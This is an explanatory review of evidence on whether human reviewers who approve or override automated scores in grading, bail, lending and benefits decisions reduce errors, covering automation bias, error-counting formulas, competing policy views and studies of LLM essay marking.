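# Does human signoff on automated grading and scoring change outcomes?

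## What a human signoff is and how to measure its effect

Schools, employers, lenders and benefits agencies use software to score people, and many of them have a person approve the score before it takes effect. That approval is a human signoff. The person who gives it, the reviewer, may be a teacher, examiner, recruiter, credit officer or caseworker. The reviewer either accepts the software's score or overrides it by replacing it with a different one. Organisations usually adopt signoff as a safeguard, so that someone with the authority to change a score can catch some of the software's mistakes. But a reviewer can also replace a correct score with a wrong one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person to an automated process does not in itself produce better outcomes.

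Suppose grading software gives a pupil's essay 5 out of 10, and the teacher must confirm the mark or enter another. If the essay deserves an 8, the signoff helps when the teacher enters 8, or even 7, but changes nothing when the teacher confirms the 5. If the essay deserves a 2, the 5 is too generous, and the pupil has no reason to complain. These marks come from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), an experiment with Greek teachers by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos.

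### Forms of review

Signoff covers several procedures, and they differ first of all in which errors the reviewer gets a chance to see.

In the simplest version, the teacher opens the essay with the machine's score of 5 beside it, then approves or changes the score. The teacher sees every essay, so they can correct any error, whether harsh or lenient. But they also see the machine's score before forming their own opinion. If the teacher accepts the 5 mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

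Blind second scoring removes that drawback. A person marks the essay without seeing the machine's mark, and someone then compares the two. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe how this works for essays in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. A human rater and a program named e-rater each mark the essay. If the marks do not diverge, the human mark stands. If they do, a second human reads the essay and the two human marks are averaged. The machine's mark only determines whether the essay gets a second reader. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for contributory scoring, which instead combines the human and machine marks into one. Blind scoring can catch any error on which the person and the machine disagree, but not an error they share, such as both giving 5 to an essay worth 8.

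Many organisations cannot afford to have people read everything, so software flags the doubtful cases and staff review only those. Even a good reviewer then cannot catch an error in an unflagged case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a simulation of error checking in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, and 17 did if detection was weaker. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the counts were 27 and 25, so this procedure depended less on the flags. However, flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so any error that staff failed to correct at the first attempt remained, and a lower success rate in correcting flags reduced the count to 24.

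Researchers call it an omission error when nobody acts because the system failed to flag a problem. A reviewer who approves a wrong score makes a commission error. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace the distinction to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. They also point out that a triage system that flags cases this way determines how much human judgment each case receives, and what kind.

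One-sided review means that people check only one kind of machine outcome, such as fails or rejections. Our teacher, for example, might see only the essays that the software failed. The teacher could then correct wrongful fails but not wrongful passes, so the pass rate can only rise or stay the same. If half of the software's errors are wrongful passes, even a perfect reviewer of fails will correct at most half of the errors.

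Review on appeal is narrower still, since it begins only when a pupil objects. Pupils may appeal a score that is too low, such as a 5 for work worth an 8, but they will not appeal one that is too high. A small number of appeals also does not show that the scores are good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that using it will count against them.

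### Automation bias, anchoring, complacency and algorithm aversion

Even when reviewers are looking at the right case, they can make errors that psychologists have named. The literature uses some of these names loosely, so this section applies each one to the essay with the 5.

Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence that contradicts it. For example, a teacher might confirm a machine's mark of 5 when the essay in front of them deserves an 8. Confirming the mark without access to the essay would also be a mistake, but not automation bias, because the teacher would have no evidence against the mark.

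In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak from strong automation bias. Weak automation bias is a form of negligence in which the reviewer never consults the contrary evidence, as when a teacher glances at an essay's first paragraph and clicks approve. In strong automation bias, the reviewer considers the evidence but defers to the machine anyway, as when a teacher reads the essay, thinks it is worth an 8, and confirms the software's 5 because the teacher assumes the software knows better. Asking the teacher to read more carefully will not correct the strong form.

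The strong form may not be a bias at all, since a teacher who lacks confidence may be sensible to trust a tool with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, though without much confidence, and then defers to an AI's high-risk label. The officer knows that the data behind the label include too few people with irregular gig-economy incomes, like this applicant, so general trust in the tool does not justify deferring to it here. That seems right, but it shows that unreasonable deference is possible without showing that it is common.

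The empirical evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues cite varies in strength. They cite *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on view. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert adopted an AI figure that contradicted the expert's earlier one. The switch improved the answer in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but after two weeks an expert who accepted the AI's figure may no longer have remembered giving a different one. A trust game they also cite is better evidence, because the players formed their judgment shortly before the advice arrived. Among players who thought a partner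 very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

Teachers can also defer for reasons other than bias. A teacher with three hundred essays and one afternoon cannot read them all, and a teacher who must justify every change to the head of department has a reason to leave the 5 unchanged. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude unreasonable workload and institutional pressure from their concept of bias, and training the teacher would fix neither. Even a little extra effort can be enough to discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task and corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

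Anchoring is the pull of a number already seen on one's own estimate, whoever supplied the number. This time the teacher reads the essay properly and would have given it 8, but with the 5 on the page settles on 7. Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice:

(final mark − initial mark) / (advice − initial mark)

A teacher who first gives an 8, sees the machine's 5 and settles on 7 has moved (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or one third, of the way to the machine's score. Zero means that the teacher ignored the advice, and one means full adoption. Researchers can distinguish anchoring from automation bias by attributing the same score to a colleague, as Goulas and colleagues did for some of their teachers. If the teacher moves just as far towards a colleague's 5, the shift is due to anchoring on the number rather than automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced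 the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. But no group in their study saw the same figures from a human, so the result cannot show how much of the influence was specific to AI.

Complacency is checking less because the machine has usually been right. It describes the teacher's behavior over a run of cases more than in any single case. After two hundred sound marks, the teacher starts to skim, whether or not the next mark is wrong. If the teacher then approves a wrong 5, the result is hard to distinguish from weak automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge the overlap.

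Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model of search to work out when checking stops saving time overall. If a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten minutes to repair it, and a missed error wastes ten hours, then checking is worthwhile only while more than about 0.85% of the machine's outputs are wrong. But someone other than the reviewer usually loses those ten hours, so a teacher who counts only their own time will stop checking far too early from the pupil's point of view.

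Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a reviewer gives a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the software correctly gives the essay a 5, but the teacher raises the mark to 7 after seeing the software blunder last week. The teacher looks vigilant in the records but has made a correct score wrong. Kazim and Tomlinson discuss research that found both under-use and over-use of automated advice, and Dutch studies in which people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether a given group of reviewers is too trusting, rather than assume it.

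### Counting errors

For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, such as pass or fail, three numbers are enough. Let *e* be the machine's error rate. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the machine's wrong scores that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of its right scores that the reviewer makes wrong. After signoff there remain the machine errors that the reviewer missed and the new ones that the reviewer introduced:

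final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Signoff helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which is the case when

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the ratio of right scores to wrong ones. A better machine leaves more right scores to spoil, so the reviewer has to be better at telling right scores from wrong ones. The table shows the results when a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of right scores checks 10,000 cases from three machines.

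| Machine's error rate | Machine errors | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors after signoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |

This reviewer's *c*/*f* is about 13, which is above the threshold of 4 for the worst machine but below the threshold of 19 for the best. With the same skill, the reviewer therefore removes more than a quarter of the worst machine's errors but increases the best machine's errors by 17%. The reviewer breaks even when the machine's error rate is just below 7%.

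The value of *f* is easy to overlook. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which works out which cases to route to people, assumes that reviewers are always right. This sets *c* to 100% and *f* to zero, so more review can never hurt accuracy. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) caution in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

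The two rates also tend to move together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) borrows a distinction from signal detection theory between sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell a wrong score from a right one. Response bias is how readily the reviewer calls a score wrong given the same evidence. Telling teachers to be more suspicious changes their response bias, which raises both *c* and *f*. Raising *c* without raising *f* requires better sensitivity, which can come from changes such as more time or better information.

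The formula weights a wrongful fail and a wrongful pass equally, so if one is worse than the other, each needs its own calculation. It also holds *c* and *f* fixed, although a reviewer who rarely sees an error may well get worse at spotting one.

### Why the override rate says little

The override rate, the share of all cases in which the reviewer overrides the machine, is the easiest figure to collect because any system that stores both scores can produce it. But it is a poor measure of review quality, since two reviewers with the same 5% override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose again that the machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who makes 500 overrides, 400 of them right, misses 100 errors and adds 100 new ones, for a total of 200. A reviewer who overrides 500 cases at random corrects only about 25 errors, missing about 475 and adding about 475 new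 ones, for a total of about 950.

Research on human reliance on AI has had the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether agreeing or switching was correct. The better experiments record the person's own first answer and then look at cases where it differs from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes: a person who was right either keeps their answer or switches, and a person who was wrong either accepts the correction or rejects it. Unlike the catch rate, this method distinguishes a teacher who would have given the essay an 8 but accepted the AI's 5 from one who would have given it a 5 anyway.

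The drawback is that the procedure is less realistic. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a teacher doing an ordinary signoff sees the machine's score at once. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay people or crowd workers as participants.

An organisation that cannot run experiments can still find out whether signoff reduces errors by auditing a sample of overrides, which takes fairly little work. In a right-or-wrong decision, each correct override removes one error and each incorrect one adds one, so signoff reduces errors compared with the machine alone exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first row of the table, only 200 of the reviewer's 485 overrides were right, so errors rose. To estimate how many errors the reviewer missed, the auditor must also sample the cases the reviewer approved. Lijo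 recommends that such audits be blind, meaning that the auditor checks finished work without knowing whether the worker had the tool.

For marks on a scale, right or wrong is too coarse. A natural measure is the share of the machine's error that the reviewer removes:

1 − |final mark − fair mark| / |machine's mark − fair mark|

If the fair mark is 8 and the machine's is 5, a teacher who enters 7 has removed two thirds of the error. One who confirms the 5 has removed none, and one who enters 4 has increased it by a third, which counts as minus one third. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) similarly counts a change to a less wrong number as an improvement. Over many essays, one should total the errors before calculating the share removed, because marks that were already right have no error to remove and can still get worse. If the software is 3 points off on two essays out of ten and exact on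 the rest, its total error is 6 points. A teacher who removes 4 of those points but shifts four of the exact marks by a point each still ends up with a total error of 6.

### Compared with what?

Suppose that teachers working alone get 12% of pass-or-fail decisions wrong, the software gets 5% wrong, and teachers who review the software's decisions get 5.85% wrong, as in the first row of the table. Review then cuts errors by about half if the baseline is teachers working alone, but raises them by 17% if the baseline is the software alone. People often cite the first result as if it showed that review improves on the software.

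Comparing machine grading with human signoff to machine grading alone isolates the effect of the signoff, which is what matters to a school that will use the software anyway. For a school that could go back to marking by hand, the comparison with human grading alone is relevant because it shows what the software contributes.

Most research compares people working with AI to people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI. The tasks varied widely and many had nothing to do with approving scores, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular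 school or bank. Because so few results include a test of the AI alone, much less is known about whether adding a person improves on the AI than about whether AI helps people.

An even stricter test requires the person and the machine together to outperform either one alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and rank it above two lower standards, taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors. A signoff without synergy can still be worth having if it improves on the machine alone.

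Other experiments keep the reviewer and the case the same and change the score shown or the name attached to it. If teachers give an essay a 7 after seeing a score of 5, and an 8 after seeing an 8, the score influences their grading. This doesn't show whether the influence makes their grading better or worse. Where the software is usually right, a reviewer who ignored it would do worse.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that different comparisons can give different answers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed bail hearings in which a judge received a computed risk recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had, so the recommendation had some influence. It did not change how often the judge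 misjudged what an arrestee would do. But the recommendations alone would have been worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

### Where no correct answer is available

The judge's accuracy in that trial was hard to measure because, when a court demands cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved on unconditional release. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and randomisation partly solves it.

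Suppose a bank shows its officers the machine's score for a random half of 2,000 applicants. In the half without scores, officers lend to 600 people, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. In the half with scores, they lend to 620, of whom 565 repay and 55 default. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but because the halves were chosen at random, each should contain about the same number of good payers, *G*. Wrong decisions are loans that default and refusals of good payers, so they total 60 + (*G* − 540) in the first half and 55 + (*G* − 565) in the second. *G* cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, which shows that officers with scores made about 30 fewer wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this holds in general if showing the score affects the outcome only through the officer's decision. The error rate of each half remains unknown.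 For the machine alone, which made no decisions in the trial, the method gives only upper and lower limits.

The effect of signoff is harder to measure for essays, since there may be no correct mark. In *Teachers' leniency*, Dagorn, Parkes and Prati had more than 1,600 French secondary-school teachers rate the same fictitious pupil transcripts, and each transcript received hundreds of ratings. With that many ratings, researchers can separate the variation in grades due to the pupil from the variation due to the teacher. They can then use the average of many independent marks as a stand-in for the fair mark and test whether signoff brings the final mark closer to it. The average is only a reference point, because it includes any prejudice the markers share.

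Langer and colleagues point out that people must choose a standard of fairness before they can count unfair outputs, and a reviewer's catch rate may be high under one standard and low under another.

Even without a standard for the correct score, researchers can measure how many scores reviewers change, by how much, in which direction and for which groups of people. They can also measure whether two reviewers given the same case arrive at the same result, but this agreement can be a misleading measure of quality. If twenty teachers see the same automated score of 5, their marks will probably cluster around it, whether the essay deserved a 5 or an 8.

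## Three views of what the signoff does

People who design, regulate and study scoring software disagree about how many machine errors reviewers catch and how many correct scores they wrongly change. Some regard signoff as a real safeguard. Others regard it as a formality that rarely stops a bad decision and makes faulty tools look acceptable. A third group thinks reviewers change outcomes, but so often for the worse that either the machine or a person should usually decide a case alone. Much of the evidence comes from bail hearings and other government decisions in which judges and officials have used risk scores for years.

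### Signoff as a safeguard

Many governments have written this view into law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that a person must keep discretion, and seven ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, similarly encourages staff to "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate". Green criticises this approach, but the people who wrote these documents believed that reviewers know things the software does not, that reviewers answer for the result, and that professionals notice bad scores.

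Software usually scores people from a fixed set of records, while a human reviewer may know more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that a worker on a child-welfare hotline also hears what the caller says. Similarly, a teacher may know that a pupil has been ill. But the power to override the software doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use such information well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to highly salient events.

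Even an unexceptional reviewer can improve outcomes when the tool is poor. In the Dane County bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues recorded 232 cases in which the judge saw the tool's recommendation and decided against it. In 162 of these, the tool had recommended cash bail and the judge did not require it. Following the tool alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble, so letting the judge disagree probably spared some of them.

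The argument from accountability is that people who sign a decision have a reason to check it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and suggest that this matters especially for elected judges. However, accountability can also encourage deference. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation are less exposed if the decision goes wrong. Defenders of signoff can reply that accountability in such cases is uneven. If reviewers have to justify overrides but never approvals, approving is safer. Reviewers who had to justify both would have less reason to defer to the score.

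De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff followed the tool less often when a technical glitch had made the displayed score wrong. Critics who doubt that professionals notice bad scores can point to RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. These figures don't establish that staff are rubber-stamping, because the 18% applies only to prisoners whom the software marked as likely to reoffend. If it marked 3.9% of prisoners that way, staff could correct every wrong mark and still agree with it 96.8% of the time. Without knowing that share, nobody can tell from the agreement rate how many errors the staff missed.

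Professionals may also notice only some kinds of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on judges in Maryland, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

Some defenders would keep the signoff even if it did not improve accuracy, because they think a person should consider each individual's circumstances. This argument is about how authorities should treat people, so counting errors cannot refute it. But an official who approves a score without opening the file has not considered anyone's circumstances, so the argument supports signoff only when reviewers read the files.

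### Signoff as a formality

Green argues that people cannot do the checking these policies expect, because they approve too much or override the wrong cases, and that requiring a signoff then does harm of its own.

The weakest policies are the easiest to satisfy. If the law restricts only decisions that a machine makes alone, an agency can get around it by having someone click approve. As with other appeals, many people will not use a right to request human review afterwards, and it helps those who do only after the decision has hurt them.

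Green concludes from the evidence that giving staff real discretion does not solve the problem either. London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that ask for "meaningful" review also ask reviewers to understand the tool and weigh all relevant information. But explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

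Green traces the difficulty to what Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check it. This is hard, but a weaker marker can still catch a stronger one's mistakes if the two make different ones. Suppose again that software gets 5% of pass-or-fail decisions wrong and teachers get 12% wrong, and that their errors are unrelated. In 10,000 cases, a teacher judging independently would disagree with the software 1,580 times, and those disagreements would include 440 of its 500 errors. The software would be right in the other 1,140, so a teacher who overrode it at every disagreement would more than double the number of errors. The disagreements are useful only if the teacher, or a second marker, can tell who is right.

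*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, found that automated recommendations have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. Judges who barely respond to a recommendation are not rubber-stamping it, though they may be ignoring good advice.

Green also argues that signoff legitimizes bad tools. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it must never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify that influence. In Green's view, the court should therefore have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on the judge. Defenders of signoff could answer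 that agencies might adopt the same tools without it, leaving people with less protection. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human review as a reason to accept a tool, but not that they would have rejected the tool otherwise.

Signoff can also shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, and one case cannot show how common such blame-shifting is. For Albright's bail judges, the recommendation may instead have shielded them from blame. The difference may be that blame falls on whoever is less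 able to deflect it.

#### Institutional oversight

Green would require agencies to justify both the tool and their review procedure with evidence before adopting either. Green calls this institutional oversight, because it moves responsibility from the person reviewing each case to the leaders who chose the system.

The agency would start with a written report on whether the tool should have any role at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and is open to inspection, and the standard rises with the stakes. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

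| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the people can perform their role. Green suggests starting with quick lab experiments on laypeople, which can reveal obvious problems, and then testing the professionals who would use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve, and should keep monitoring it afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Before the agency can use the tool, the public or a democratically accountable body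 must review the agency's report and approve the tool's use. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

This reverses the burden of proof, which seems right for a safeguard that agencies have rarely tested. But it would be slow, and a council's approval does not show that a tool works. Laboratory tests may also overstate how well reviewers perform, since staff may check more carefully in an experiment than when they have a full queue of cases. Green thinks that even perfect review would not fix a tool that is unjust in itself, and that better review would make such a tool harder to oppose. That is a reason to reject some tools, but it does not affect whether signoff catches errors.

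### Giving each case to a person or a machine

If reviewers often make good scores worse, having them check every score takes time and reduces accuracy. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested what happens when people can adjust a prediction. The study asked 292 participants in Switzerland to predict how US high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants chose whether to get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

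Participants chose the model 66% of the time even when they could not adjust its predictions. Being able to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. It also made participants more confident in their answers, but the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they changed the least accurate predictions a little less often than the others (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts when they did. The higher uptake fits Green's suspicion that a human check makes people more comfortable with software, whether or not the check works.

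The loss of accuracy is small, and the participants had little chance to do better. They saw the same nine facts as the model and never learned how their earlier predictions had turned out. A prediction could be far off simply because a student had done much better than anyone could have predicted from the profile. The experiment is therefore better evidence against adding a reviewer who has no extra information than against asking a teacher who knows the student.

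*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis covering a much wider range of tasks. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, much as in a signoff.

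The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

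These experiments mostly predate generative AI, and results have shifted somewhat since. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis showed no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But when Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis for generative AI in 2026, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, even after they excluded outlying experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, whereas in 2024 only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The newer result is more encouraging for dividing the work, though the experiments that did so may also have differed in other ways.

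Perhaps the reviewers in these experiments did badly because they had no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten had any condition in which participants found out the right answers. When the AI explained its output but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. This weakens the case for giving up on joint work, but many real reviewers get no feedback either, including teachers, who seldom find out that a mark was wrong.

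The most direct test of dividing the cases comes from Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, who had online participants judge whether statements were true. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true. Accepting its answer is then right 95% of the time, so a reviewer improves matters only by being right more often than that. More generally, if *x* is the AI's probability that a statement is true and *V*(*x*) is the share of such cases that reviewers get right after seeing *x*, it is better to automate when

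*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

This was true when the AI was confident. Participants were overconfident in their own judgment and moved too little towards the AI's answer. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones together with the AI's assessment. But withholding that assessment made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists also gained nothing on average from seeing AI predictions.

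The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, the best policy would still send some cases to people, though a smaller share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

This result does not carry over to organisations that must have people decide every case. When participants made every decision, showing them the AI's assessment significantly improved accuracy. An employer or agency that cannot automate its decisions may therefore do better by showing the AI's assessment to the people who make them.

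Dividing the work also depends on knowing when the machine is reliable. Fact-checking researchers can calibrate the AI's confidence against a database of statements with known answers. A benefits agency may have no such answers, and its software may assign high confidence to wrong decisions about an unusual group of claimants, whose cases would then never reach a person. The agency could have staff check a random sample of the automated decisions, but that would bring back some human review.

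### Where the views disagree

Evidence from schools, employers, lenders and benefits agencies can help to settle four questions on which the views differ.

| Question | If signoff is a safeguard | If signoff is a formality | If cases should go to one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers act on the machine's errors? | Often | Not reliably | Sometimes, but they also change many right scores |
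| Are their changes right? | Mostly | Often not | Mainly where people are better than the machine |
| Does deference grow? | Not where reviewers learn when to distrust the tool | Probably, as staff come to rely on the tool | Possibly, which is another reason to automate the cases the machine handles well |
| Can a better procedure repair signoff? | Yes | Partly, but bad tools would still gain legitimacy | Mainly by changing who decides which cases |

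The safeguard view would be seriously weakened if experienced reviewers, working on their usual cases, overrode right scores about as often as wrong ones, or if most of their overrides proved to be wrong. Angelova and colleagues have already reported something close to the second result for most of the bail judges they studied. Growing agreement with the machine would not be enough to undermine the view, because agreeing may be sensible. In three studies with records of individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. It would be much more damaging if reviewers caught a smaller share of wrong scores as they got used to the tool.

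Green's claim that people cannot do the checking would be weaker if ordinary staff with ordinary workloads consistently corrected more errors than they introduced, over several years and in several agencies. Results from one hotline are not enough to show this. The claim about legitimacy has to be tested separately, by looking at what agencies do when reviewers keep overriding a tool. If agencies often repair or withdraw the tool, signoff helps expose faulty tools as well as excuse them.

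The case for dividing the work would be weaker if reviewers improved on the machine's results even where its confidence is high. It would also be weaker if those high-confidence results contained frequent or serious errors, even if average accuracy was good.

None of the 74 papers that Berger and colleagues examined tested whether better procedures can repair signoff by randomly assigning some reviewers to receive feedback and others to go without. If feedback turned harmful overrides into helpful ones in such an experiment, both Green and the advocates of dividing the work would have underestimated what reviewers can do. If prompt, accurate feedback made no difference, it would be much harder to argue that signoff fails only because organisations do it badly.

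## Teachers, examiners and admissions officers reviewing machine scores

The number of errors a reviewer can correct depends on how many the machine makes. For essays, researchers estimate the machine's errors by comparing its marks with those of human examiners.

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all current that spring, marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Researchers compared the results with the official marks. British universities sort marks into five classes, from a first down to a fail. The models chose the same class as the examiners for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The overall match was about 44% because Manchester Metropolitan supplied more than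 half of the essays.

The researchers suspect that the models did best on the Cambridge essays because those marks varied least. A model that gives mostly middling marks will often be right when most essays deserve them. On average, each model marked an essay worth 75 out of 100 several points too low and an essay worth 50 several points too high. The models also gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. They gave the same or similar marks when they graded an essay again, and they agreed with one another more than with the examiners. Running the software twice, or using a second model, would therefore miss many of these errors.

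Some of the mismatch must come from the examiners, since two of them would not always choose the same class either. But the researchers used 153 of the 761 essays to pick each model's best instructions and then included those essays in the final results, which may make the models look slightly better than they are.

Older models have a more varied record. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The most common measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

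1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference if the same marks were paired at random)

On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It squares the differences between marks, so one mark that is 4 points off counts as much as sixteen that are 1 point off. Most values fell between 0.30 and 0.80, with extremes of −0.10 and 0.97. Instructions made a large difference. When Masikisiki and colleagues added sample essays to the scoring guide, ChatGPT's agreement with human markers rose from 0.14 to 0.53. Twenty of the 65 studies reported correlations, which can hide the errors that a reviewer should catch. For example, software that marks every essay two points lower than the human marker does still correlates perfectly with the human marks.

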